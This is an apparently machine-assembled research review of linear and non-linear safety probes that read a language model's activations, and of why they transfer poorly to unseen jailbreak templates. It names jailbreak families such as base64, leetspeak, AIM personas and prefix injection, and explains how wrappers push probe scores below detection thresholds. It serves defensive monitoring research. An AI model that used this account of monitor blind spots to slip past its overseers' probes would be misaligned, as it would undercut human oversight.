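# Probe depth and the transfer of safety probes to unseen attack templates

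## What a safety probe reads and what it means to hold a template out

A safety probe is a small classifier that works on a large language model's internal numbers instead of the text. It takes some of the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt and returns a score. A high score means that the prompt probably contains something the operator wants to catch: a request for help with a crime, a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse), or a prompt injection (instructions that a third party has planted in an email or web page the model reads on a user's behalf). Probes add little computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports that a probe needs a few hundred labelled examples and, for each input, one matrix multiplication.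 *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports an added delay of about 4 milliseconds.

A probe can separate attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly on one collection because the attacks in it share a template, and then fail when attackers change the template. Whether it fails may depend on depth, meaning how far into the model the probe reads.

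### One vector per token per layer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to each token's vector. One comes from an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens; the other comes from a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, write the update, leaving out some normalisation, as

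h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where i is the token's position, l the layer, a the attention output and m the MLP output. Researchers call the running sum h the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation, the usual input to a probe.

A simple probe uses only one of the many activation vectors a model produces for a prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) records 29 vectors at the last token of each question, one before the first layer and one after each of 28 layers. Each vector holds 2,048 numbers. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the same model would produce 2,900 such vectors, or nearly six million numbers.

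From that vector h, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The offset b is also learned, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total, w·h + b, to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −1) and offset −0.4. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the sigmoid gives a probability of about 0.60. Training adjusts w and b until p is high on examples labelled as attacks and low on harmless ones.

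The weights define one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it. As Tsatsos notes, moving the activation at right angles to w does not change the score. If the probe performs well, therefore, some direction at this layer separates the training classes. Good performance does not show what property that direction tracks or whether the model uses it.

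### Choices in building a probe

The choice of layer gets the most attention, and there is no standard rule for it. Tsatsos tries every layer, using only training data, and picks the best. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which part of the data he held out. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found validation scores near 1.0 at most layers. Such scores give very little guidance on depth, so they broke near-ties in favour of the layer closest to the middle.

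A probe's results also depend on its readout position, the token or tokens whose activations it uses. Many probes use the last token of the prompt, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt. Chat models add a few formatting tokens after the user's message to open the reply, so "last token" can mean the last formatting token or the last token of the message. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared these two positions on Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of harmful requests, the probe's accuracy was 65% at the last formatting token and 43% at the end of the user's message. On a set of injected emails, it was 29% at the last formatting token and 71% at the end of the message.

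A probe can also score many tokens, in which case it needs a pooling rule to combine their scores into one. Suppose a ten-token attack has eight tokens that score 0.05 and two neighbouring tokens that score 0.95, while a ten-token harmless text has nine tokens that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.90. The mean is 0.23 for the attack and about 0.14 for the harmless text, so a cut-off of 0.5 misses the attack. The maximum is 0.95 for the attack and 0.90 for the harmless text, so the same cut-off flags both. Averaging each pair of neighbours and taking the highest average gives 0.95 and about 0.48, so only the attack is flagged. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adopts a rule similar to this last one, with learned attention weights that determine how much each token counts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also averages scores over consecutive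 tokens, so that one stray token cannot cause a whole text to be flagged.

The direction a probe finds depends on how it pools activations across tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that, at the same layer of the same model, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one found with maximum pooling. Referring to "the harm direction" at a layer is therefore imprecise without specifying the pooling method.

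The classifier can be linear or non-linear. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes both as w·φ(h) + b. In a linear probe, φ(h) = h. In a non-linear probe, φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e), where E and e are an additional learned matrix and offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This allows a curved boundary between the classes. A curved boundary can fit a property that no flat one separates, but it can also fit the quirks of the training set more closely. Testing on different data is the only way to find out which has happened.

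### Why depth might matter

There is decent evidence that different layers do different work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped layers in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four overlapping stages. In the earliest layers, attention falls disproportionately on the previous five tokens, and the model joins word pieces into words and names. Middle layers build features that depend on context. About halfway through, the model begins to convert those features into a prediction of the next token, and the last layers sharpen that prediction. They note that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that by layer 2 the model has mostly reassembled a word split into two tokens, and by layer 6, about a fifth of the way up, a word split into six.

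An activation from a very early layer should therefore reflect mainly its own token and a few neighbours, while a later one can reflect what the prompt as a whole asks for. Reported probe accuracies partly fit this. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports 76% in shallow layers, rising to 93% in later ones. He and colleagues found accuracy near 99% from about layer 10 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. But *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC (a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect) of about 0.9 from early layers as well as from the final ones. Vocabulary may explain the early-layer result, since a probe doesn't need context if a word such as "explosive" appears in only one class. Tsatsos points out that the two classes use visibly different words in most collections of harmful requests, and that a classifier that sees only the text does almost as well as a probe.

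I don't think the layer studies show that deeper probes should transfer better to new templates. They show at which layers information becomes available. Later layers can represent the harmful meaning of a request, but they can also represent the template around it, such as a role-play frame. When both signals are available, how a probe uses them depends on its training data.

### Templates, families and the ladder of tests

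A template is a fixed wrapper of words or formatting into which an attacker inserts a request. A harmless example is "You are a lighthouse keeper teaching an apprentice. The apprentice asks: [request]. Answer in character." The request can be anything from how to descale a kettle to something a model should refuse. A template family is a group of templates that share wording, structure or attack method. "Write a scene in which a retired baker answers a neighbour who asks: [request]" belongs to the same family as the lighthouse template, because in both an invented character makes the request. "Complete this table. Title: [request]. Columns: step, tool, time" belongs to another family.

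Families have soft edges. He and colleagues use a scheme that sorts jailbreaks into five types according to how the attacker produces the prompt:

- a search that uses the model's gradients to find a suffix of odd-looking text
- evolutionary mutation of existing prompts
- fixed templates, such as nested fictional scenes
- rules that rewrite the request, for instance as a code-completion task
- several language models refining a prompt together

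One evolutionary method in their study, GPTFuzzer, mutates templates that people wrote, so a test that treats it as new may contain a good deal of wording that was already in the probe's training data under another method's name.

A held-out test measures the probe on data left out of its training set. The strength of the test depends on what is left out, and the usual choices range from weak to strong.

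| Test | Absent from training | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts in known templates | The individual requests | The whole wrapper |
| New templates of a known family | The exact wording of the wrapper | Its structure and approach |
| A new attack method | The way the attacker builds the prompt | The underlying requests, the harmless comparison prompts, the formatting of the source |
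| A new dataset | All examples from that source | Topics, and templates that circulate publicly |
| A new application | The product's tools, documents and tasks | The attack wording |

An ordinary random split covers only the top row of the table. Fomin trained a probe on a pool of 18 datasets and got an AUROC of 0.996 under random splits, but 0.912 when he left out each dataset in turn (leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO). Tsatsos's probes show a similar drop between two tests that are both stricter than a random split. He trained them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe questions ("How can I kill a Python process?" against "How can I kill a person?"). They scored between 0.88 and 0.93 across four models when he left out a whole group of related question types, and between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors.

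The table's order is a rule of thumb, because each row varies something different and a test can be strict in one respect and lax in another. The training data for TaskTracker, an earlier injection detector, left out some attack types, but Fomin observes that the detector was trained and tested within the same datasets. Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant working in banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They trained on two of these applications and tested on the other two. This was a hard test because no tool, document or task carried over, but the attack template in their main test cases was also in the training data. A probe can therefore pass on a new application without having been tested on a new template.

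### Ranking well and still missing the attack

AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless input. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one and flags any input that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold.

Invented scores show how the two can come apart.

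| | Attack scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Attacks caught at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known template | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| New template | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 |

Four attacks and four harmless inputs make 16 pairs. On the new template, the attack scores higher in every pair except the one where the attack scores 0.15 and the harmless input 0.30, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The monitor still catches none of the attacks, because their scores all fall below its threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would catch three of the four with no false positives, but the operator would have to know that the scores had dropped. Scores can also drift upwards. If every harmless input on some new template scored 0.6 or more and every attack 0.9 or more, the AUROC could still be 1 while the monitor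 flagged all the traffic.

Real probes behave like this. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The ranking had also worsened, so the threshold was only partly responsible. Kale and Vishwanath provide a cleaner case. They compared a standard injection probe with one trained on additional examples. In new applications, their probe was more reliable at ranking plain-text attacks above the same conversations without the attack (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). But at the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 58% of those attacks, while the standard probe flagged 95%. Which probe transferred better therefore depends on whether one measures ranking or detection at a fixed threshold. An operator can avoid part of the problem, without needing examples of attacks, by choosing a threshold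 that flags, say, 1% of the new application's ordinary traffic.

A high AUROC can also be misleading when attacks are rare. For example, a probe run on 10,000 attacks and 990,000 harmless inputs might rank 1% of the harmless inputs above every attack and the other 99% below. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one attack would also flag 9,900 harmless inputs.

### A probe with two features

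Two features are enough to explain why a probe can score very well on its own test and fail on a new template. Let T be 1 if the prompt uses a certain template and 0 if not, and let H be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if not. Every training attack is a harmful request in the template, so it has (T, H) = (1, 1), and every harmless example is an ordinary question outside the template, so it has (T, H) = (0, 0).

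Many lines separate these two points. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, has a definite preference among them: on separable data its solution approaches the maximum-margin one as the penalty on large weights goes to zero, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain. The maximum-margin solution has the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that still put every attack at +1 or higher and every harmless example at −1 or lower. In this case that means

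w_T + w_H + b ≥ 1 and b ≤ −1

so the two weights must add up to at least 2. The smallest sum of squares under that condition splits the weight evenly: w_T = w_H = 1, with b = −1. The score before the sigmoid is T + H − 1.

Training never included a harmless request in the template, (1, 0), or a harmful request outside it, (0, 1). Both score 0 (1 + 0 − 1 and 0 + 1 − 1), and the sigmoid of 0 is exactly 0.5. The probe therefore cannot distinguish these two cases, even though it is perfect on its training data and on fresh prompts drawn from the same mix.

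Adding a harmless request in the template, (1, 0), to the training data with the label "harmless" fixes this. This example is a matched negative, which shares the attack's setting and lacks only the attack. It adds the condition w_T + b ≤ −1. Subtracting that from the condition on the attacks gives w_H ≥ 2, and the smallest solution is w_T = 0, w_H = 2 and b = −1. All the weight is now on harm, so the harmful request outside the template scores +1, which is correct.

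The weights were equal in the original case partly because both features had the same scale. Suppose the activation records the template as 3 instead of 1, so that the attacks sit at (3, 1). The solution becomes w_T = 0.6, w_H = 0.2 and b = −1. A harmless request in the template then scores +0.8 and is flagged, while a harmful one outside it scores −0.8 and is not. Holstege and colleagues show more generally that the training objective favors putting weight on directions along which the data vary a lot. This is one plausible reason depth could matter, since the relative size of the template and harm signals could change from layer to layer. But the training score would be perfect at all of those layers, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

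The repair is less reliable in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 synthetic examples with 300 features. One feature always gave the right label. Another, ten times larger, was a shortcut (a feature that separates the training examples without being the property of interest) and gave the wrong label on roughly 100 of the examples. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut usually gave the wrong label. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the exceptions with the 298 noise features. A probe with 4,096 weights may likewise fit a handful of matched negatives using noise and keep relying on the shortcut, which is a reason to check the repaired probe on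 templates that neither its attacks nor its matched negatives have used.

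## Thirty-five jailbreak methods, with one method held out at a time

Researchers can rewrite one harmful request with dozens of jailbreak methods, so they can easily test a probe on a method absent from its training data. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) wrote each of 300 harmful requests once plainly and once with each of 35 attack methods, making 10,800 prompts. Some methods disguise the request, for instance in base64 (an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits) or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. Others give the model a persona meant to override its safety instructions, as AIM does, or put a series of invented dialogues before the request. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase.

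They ran the prompts on five open-weight chat models with 28 to 36 layers: Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

### A label that depends on the wrapper

The probes predicted whether each attack succeeded, not whether the prompt was harmful, because all 10,800 prompts contain a harmful request. To label the attempts, Kirch and colleagues used the HarmBench autograder, a language model that classifies whether the target model's response carries out the harmful request. A response with warnings still counts as a success, but a vague one does not.

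A probe trained on this label predicts whether the jailbreak succeeds, which depends partly on the wrapper. An ideal harm probe should give the same result with any wrapper, because a request for help with a burglary is harmful in all 36 formats. Success also depends on the model. AIM worked on more than 90% of the requests with Ministral-8B, while no method worked on more than 14% with Llama-3.2-3B. A success probe could therefore fail on a new attack even if the model had a perfectly general representation of harm.

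Some evidence suggests that models still represent harmful requests as harmful under attack. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which the model accurately represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a possible mechanism. Attacks strongly suppress certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) in early layers, while other heads in the middle layers stay active on harmful content with or without an attack. An operator who wants to catch harmful requests can use that middle-layer signal, and would also want to flag failed attacks, which a success probe learns to let through.

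Success is also a noisy label. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks written in low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when they judged responses by keywords and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged them. When they sampled 100 responses to each request without changing its wording, the success rate was 50% according to the language-model judge. A label based on one response may therefore depend partly on chance.

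Kirch and colleagues checked their autograder against a second one, StrongREJECT, and found a rank correlation of 0.82. Each point in that comparison is the success rate of one attack on one model, so the correlation shows that the two graders rank attacks in roughly the same order. It doesn't show how often they agree on individual responses, which are what the probes are trained on.

The success rates also changed greatly between versions of the study. In the 2024 version of *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper reported that an attack using five invented dialogues jailbroke Gemma-7B 83% of the time, more than any other method, and AIM 66% of the time. In the 2025 version, the five-dialogue attack is one of the two least successful on the same model, and the best method reaches 35%. Both versions used the HarmBench autograder, so the difference presumably comes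 from how the researchers built the prompts or generated the responses. The Gemma results from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Known attacks and depth

For the test on known attacks, Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half the attempts had succeeded. They trained on 80% and tested on the other 20%, with every attack method in both parts. They compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones: an MLP with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer.

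The accuracy of single-layer probes rose with depth, though Kirch and colleagues describe the rise as slight. They also trained "multilayer" probes on activations averaged across all layers, and these reached between 70% and 89% accuracy. The linear version was at least as accurate as the MLP on all five models, so the results on known attacks gave no evidence that a curved boundary was necessary.

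They then tested the probes trained at one layer on every other layer, using the same kinds of attacks. Probes did better on layers above their own than on layers below. This makes sense, since whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Mean accuracy across layers was 54% to 67% for linear probes and 57% to 68% for MLPs. The MLPs' advantage was under 3 percentage points on every model, although on Ministral-8B they exceeded 80% accuracy on 33% of layer pairs, compared with 17% for linear probes.

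A model's early layers already register the wrapper, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts separate reliably there. Whether a jailbreak succeeds becomes easier to predict in later layers, possibly because the information moves to the tokens that a last-token probe uses. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would make it refuse a jailbreak it had complied with. In earlier layers, the most effective changes were to the tokens of the user's request. In later layers, almost all were to punctuation and to the formatting tokens after the request.

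Neither version of the paper shows whether the rise with depth extends to new attacks. Kirch and colleagues published the transfer results without a breakdown by layer. The 2024 version used only layer 17 of Gemma's 28, which Kirch, Field and Casper say they chose arbitrarily before the experiments.

### Ten attacks, each left out in turn

The transfer test in the 2025 version is like leave-one-dataset-out, but it holds out attacks instead of datasets. Kirch and colleagues made ten datasets from the ten most successful attacks, leaving a different attack out of each, and split each dataset 80/20 into training and test data. They then tested each probe on the attack left out of its dataset. The table shows the average results on the held-out attacks, the accuracy on known attacks, and the attacks' success rates.

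| Model | Success rate, all attacks | Success rate, best attack | Linear, known attacks | MLP, known attacks | Linear, unseen attack | MLP, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 35% | 77% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 40% | 87% | 86% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 14% | 83% | 81% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 36% | over 90% | 89% | 87% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12% | over 60% | 81% | 81% | 41% | 51% |

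The transformer probe averaged between 48% and 62% on unseen attacks for four of the models and 76% for Ministral-8B. This matches the paper's summary that mean accuracy was under 70% for every model except Ministral-8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. The published shares of results above 80% are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the calculation included a control probe with no attack left out alongside the ten real tests. If so, the true averages may be a few points lower.

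The sample sizes also suggest that the transfer test used only ten attacks rather than 35, so each probe learned from nine. The control probe had 600 test prompts, which is 20% of 3,000, the exact number that ten attacks on 300 requests would produce. Some of the nine attacks closely resemble the one left out. The ten most successful formats on Gemma-7B include two kinds of style injection and two kinds of prefix injection, and those on Ministral-8B include both the 5-dialogue and the 25-dialogue attack. On Llama-3.2-3B, the plain request with no attack ranks fourth. All the attacks also use the same 300 requests, so the probes weren't tested on new ones. Both kinds of overlap should make transfer easier, which makes the low accuracies more striking.

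### What a guesser would score

Kirch and colleagues write that accuracy on unseen attacks "often falls below the random guessing baseline", which their chart marks with a dashed line, but they don't say how they computed that baseline. This matters because the test appears to use all the attempts, with successes and failures in their natural proportions, since each unseen attack has 300 test prompts, one for every request. For most attacks, failures are far more common.

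On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful attack worked 14% of the time. For that attack, a coin toss would predict the outcome correctly 50% of the time, and guessing "success" at random for 14% of prompts would be correct about 76% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²). Always answering "failure" would be correct 86% of the time, and more often for less successful attacks. The linear probe's average accuracy of 64% is better than a coin toss but much worse than always answering "failure".

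An average accuracy of 64% means about 108 errors per 300 attempts. At most 42 of the 300 were successes, so at least 66 of the errors must be failed attacks that the probe labelled as successes. False alarms therefore outnumber misses. A new wrapper may have pushed all the scores up past the threshold, but accuracy alone can't distinguish that from a probe that has stopped working.

The 2024 version has a cleaner baseline because Kirch, Field and Casper balanced the test set for each of nine unseen attacks, so chance was exactly 50%. On Gemma-7B, the linear probe fell from 93% on known attacks to an average of 64% on unseen ones, and the MLP fell from 87% to 59%. Transfer was weak but better than chance on average, and worse than chance for some attacks. The test sets had only 62 to 202 prompts, and an accuracy of 64% on 62 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points.

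### Whether different attacks use different features

Kirch and colleagues infer from the drop in accuracy that different jailbreak methods exploit distinct, non-linear features of prompts. The drop is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the probes mostly learned to recognise which method a prompt used.

Suppose ten methods succeed 30% of the time and another 25 succeed 1% of the time. With 300 requests each, there are 975 successes, 900 of them from the ten strong methods. A balanced dataset pairs these with 975 randomly chosen failures, about 215 from the strong methods and 760 from the weak ones. A probe that predicts success for every strong method and failure for every weak one gets 900 successes and 760 failures right, for an accuracy of 85%. The real probes scored about the same, yet this probe contains no information about why one request succeeds and another fails.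 On a new method, it would make much the same prediction for all 300 prompts. If that method succeeded 30% of the time, the probe's accuracy would be about 30% if the method resembled the strong ones and about 70% if it resembled the weak ones.

The activations contain enough information to tell the attack methods apart. When Kirch, Field and Casper plotted how each attack changed the activation at layer 17, the points clustered by method. They take the clusters as a sign that the methods may exploit different mechanisms. But a base64 string and a role-play scene would form separate clusters in any representation that records the text, even if both defeated the model's training in the same way.

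Recognising the attack method could also explain the exception. Ministral-8B complies with the best attacks on most requests, so a probe that predicts success for anything resembling a strong attack will usually be right about a new one. High accuracy on Ministral-8B would then come from the attacks' success rates rather than from features that all jailbreaks share. But this can't be the full explanation, because on the balanced test sets of the 2024 version, a probe that made the same prediction for every prompt using a given method would score exactly 50%, and the linear probe averaged 64%.

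One can distinguish the explanations by measuring the probe's AUROC within a single unseen attack. All 300 prompts then have the same wrapper, so an AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the probe had learned little beyond the method. Training could also use as many failures as successes from each method. The failures would then act as matched negatives, and the method alone would no longer predict the label.

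The transfer test gives little support to the claim about non-linearity. The linear probe did better than the MLP on unseen attacks for three of the five models, and worse on Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Kirch and colleagues base that claim mainly on causal interventions, in which they used the probes to alter activations while the model was answering. The MLP generally changed compliance more than the linear probe did.

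They acknowledge that, besides the distinct features they found, universal ones may exist that their probes failed to capture. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery report that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks also weakened jailbreaks of quite different kinds, which suggests a common mechanism. The two findings are compatible, because pushing a model along one direction may make it refuse almost everything, even if that direction poorly predicts which attempts succeed without intervention.

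All five models in the 2025 version date from 2024. Newer models may resist many of these attacks, which would leave a probe few successful jailbreaks to learn from. Kumar and Ahuja studied newer models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-8B, but they aimed to explain individual jailbreaks and did not test a probe on an unseen attack. No later study appears to have repeated the hold-one-out test on newer models.

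## Probes trained on plain harmful requests and tested on jailbreaks

A developer without jailbreaks to train on can still train a probe on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, and hope it recognises a harmful request inside a jailbreak template. Doda (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B in *Before the Last Token*. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that Han, Qian and colleagues introduced in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025).

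Of the two features T (template) and H (harm), T is 0 in every training prompt here. The smallest weights that separate the classes therefore put no weight on T, so the probe cannot learn the template as a shortcut. If the probe fails on jailbreaks, the template must have changed something in the activation that the probe uses.

### The SafeSwitch probe and its misses

The probe takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, reduces it to 64 numbers with a learned matrix, sets the negative ones to zero and computes a score. If the score is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds extra output weights that steer the model towards a refusal with an explanation. If it is below 0.5, the model answers as it normally would.

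Han and colleagues built their harmless training examples from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests in 45 categories that a model should refuse. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request by replacing the harmful content words with innocent ones. For example, a request about poisoning a neighbour's dog became a request about desserts for a friend's party, with the same sentence structure. A probe therefore can't use sentence structure to separate the classes, though it could still use vocabulary.

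Han and colleagues also compared layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes' F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) rose with depth and passed 85% in the last few layers. They conclude that deeper layers work best for a probe that reads only the prompt. However, they tested on a random 80/20 split, so they did not measure how well probes at each layer transfer to new templates. Doda does not state which layer the probes read, but a late layer seems likely for Llama because Doda used Han and colleagues' released probe for that model.

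Doda made jailbreaks by inserting SORRY-Bench requests held out of training into templates from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks and harmful requests. The false-positive rates come from the harmless questions in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SORRY-Bench requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
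| SORRY-Bench requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught at least 99.2% of the plain requests in AdvBench, another collection, and at least 96.2% of HarmBench's requests without a template, so a new source of requests did not cause the drop. Doda also argues that a lower threshold wouldn't help, because the probes would flag even more of XSTest. That seems right for a product whose users ask similar questions, although flagging 23% to 36% of them would already rule the probe out there.

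Doda reports one recall figure for all templates together, which is a poor guide to recall on any particular template family. The Llama probe caught 650 of 900 jailbreaks. If there were ten templates with 90 requests each, the same total could come from catching about 72% under every template, or from catching everything under seven templates and only 20 of 270 requests under the other three. An attacker who can try several templates would do far better in the second case.

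### Directions the probe barely uses

Doda first looked for the missing information in the geometry of the last token's activation. The probe's first matrix has 64 rows, and any part of an activation perpendicular to all of them has no effect on the score. For a direction d, the share that can affect the score is

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Π projects d onto the space that the rows span. If that space were just the horizontal axis of a plane, the direction (3, 4) would have E = 9/25, or 36%.

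The direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average harmful one had an E of 9.0% on Llama, 12.3% on Mistral and 12.6% on OLMo3. The direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed jailbreak had an E of only 3.5%, 2.4% and 3.2%. So missed jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts mostly along directions that don't affect the probe's output.

The percentages are low but higher than chance. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would have an expected E of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. E is almost six times that for the harm direction and about twice that for the missed-jailbreak direction.

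The comparison is also somewhat circular. Doda picked out the missed jailbreaks by their low probe scores, and prompts selected that way will tend to differ from harmless ones in ways the probe doesn't register. Doda also found that within the probe's 64-dimensional space, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks lines up well with the harm direction (cosine similarity 0.68 to 0.78). This finding has the same problem, because the probe learned to score along roughly that direction, so sorting prompts by score should produce this alignment. Using the average of all jailbreaks, caught and missed, would avoid the problem.

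Widening the probe did not consistently improve recall on jailbreaks. Doda increased the width from 64 to 1,024 in four steps. Recall rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. On Mistral it moved between 83.1% and 91.9% with no clear trend, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. These results would fit a limit set by the training data rather than by the probe's width. A wider probe can use more directions, but training on plain prompts does not favor the ones that matter when a request is inside a jailbreak wrapper.

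### Reading earlier tokens

Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks. In 279 of the 696 misses, the original request appeared word for word inside the template, so Doda could compare scores within the request with the score at the prompt's last token. All 279 crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. Plain SORRY-Bench requests didn't show this drop, as the average at the last token was still 0.929 in a sample of 50.

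Doda concludes that evidence of harm is visible earlier in the prompt and lost by the end. However, harmless prompts also produce high scores before the last token. On Llama, the highest score in each harmless XSTest question also averaged 0.998, while the last-token score averaged 0.229. Maximum pooling flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest question on all three models. The probes were trained only on last tokens, and their scores at other tokens apparently mean very little, so a score of 0.998 inside a harmful request is weak evidence that the probe has detected harm.

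A probe trained on plain requests, where harm and refusal usually go together, could rely on signs of refusal and miss a jailbreak that has suppressed them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea with results from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At each token position they studied, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to harmful requests that the model accepted. At the last token of the user's message, most of these requests were closer to the harmful average. At the last formatting token, most were closer to the harmless average, though in Llama-2 this was true only in later layers. The model's decision about refusing seems to dominate at that final position.

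Doda's alternative to maximum pooling models the whole sequence of tokens in the user's message. It compresses each token's activation to 64 dimensions and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each with its own typical values. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

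s = (1/T) · [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)]

and the threshold comes from the plain training prompts alone. This method caught 98.1% of jailbreaks on Llama and 97.0% on each of the other two models. False positives on XSTest fell to 9.5% on Llama, 15.0% on Mistral and 6.0% on OLMo3.

These results would be much more convincing if the tests had included harmless requests in the same HarmBench templates. Jailbreak templates are long and strange, while XSTest questions are short, and a model fitted to plain prompts might give anything long and strange a high score. Doda found that length correlates only weakly to moderately with the score within each test set, but length could still affect the comparison between sets. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* adds to this concern by showing that, in Llama-3-70B, the attention heads that keep signalling harm under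 attack get their positive contribution largely from the template's tokens, while the typical contribution from the harmful request is near zero. Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool and does not claim it is ready to use as a detector.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, wrapped harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They presented 100 requests of each kind both plainly and in a wrapper, with five families of wrapper spread evenly across the two classes. Their score uses attention patterns instead of the residual stream, but they also trained it on plain data, from BeaverTails. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC for harmful intent was 0.936 on plain prompts and 0.803 on wrapped ones. Since the wrapper couldn't reveal which requests were harmful, this result shows that some evidence of harm remains after wrapping, though clearly less.

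Successful attacks were harder to catch than failed ones. Llama produced harmful text for 27 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, and those 27 usually scored lower than the 73 that failed (AUROC 0.220). A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts would have blocked 31 of the failed attacks and 4 of the successful ones. Doda did not check which jailbreaks worked. If the same pattern holds for Doda's jailbreaks, the 72% recall overstates how much harm the probe would prevent.

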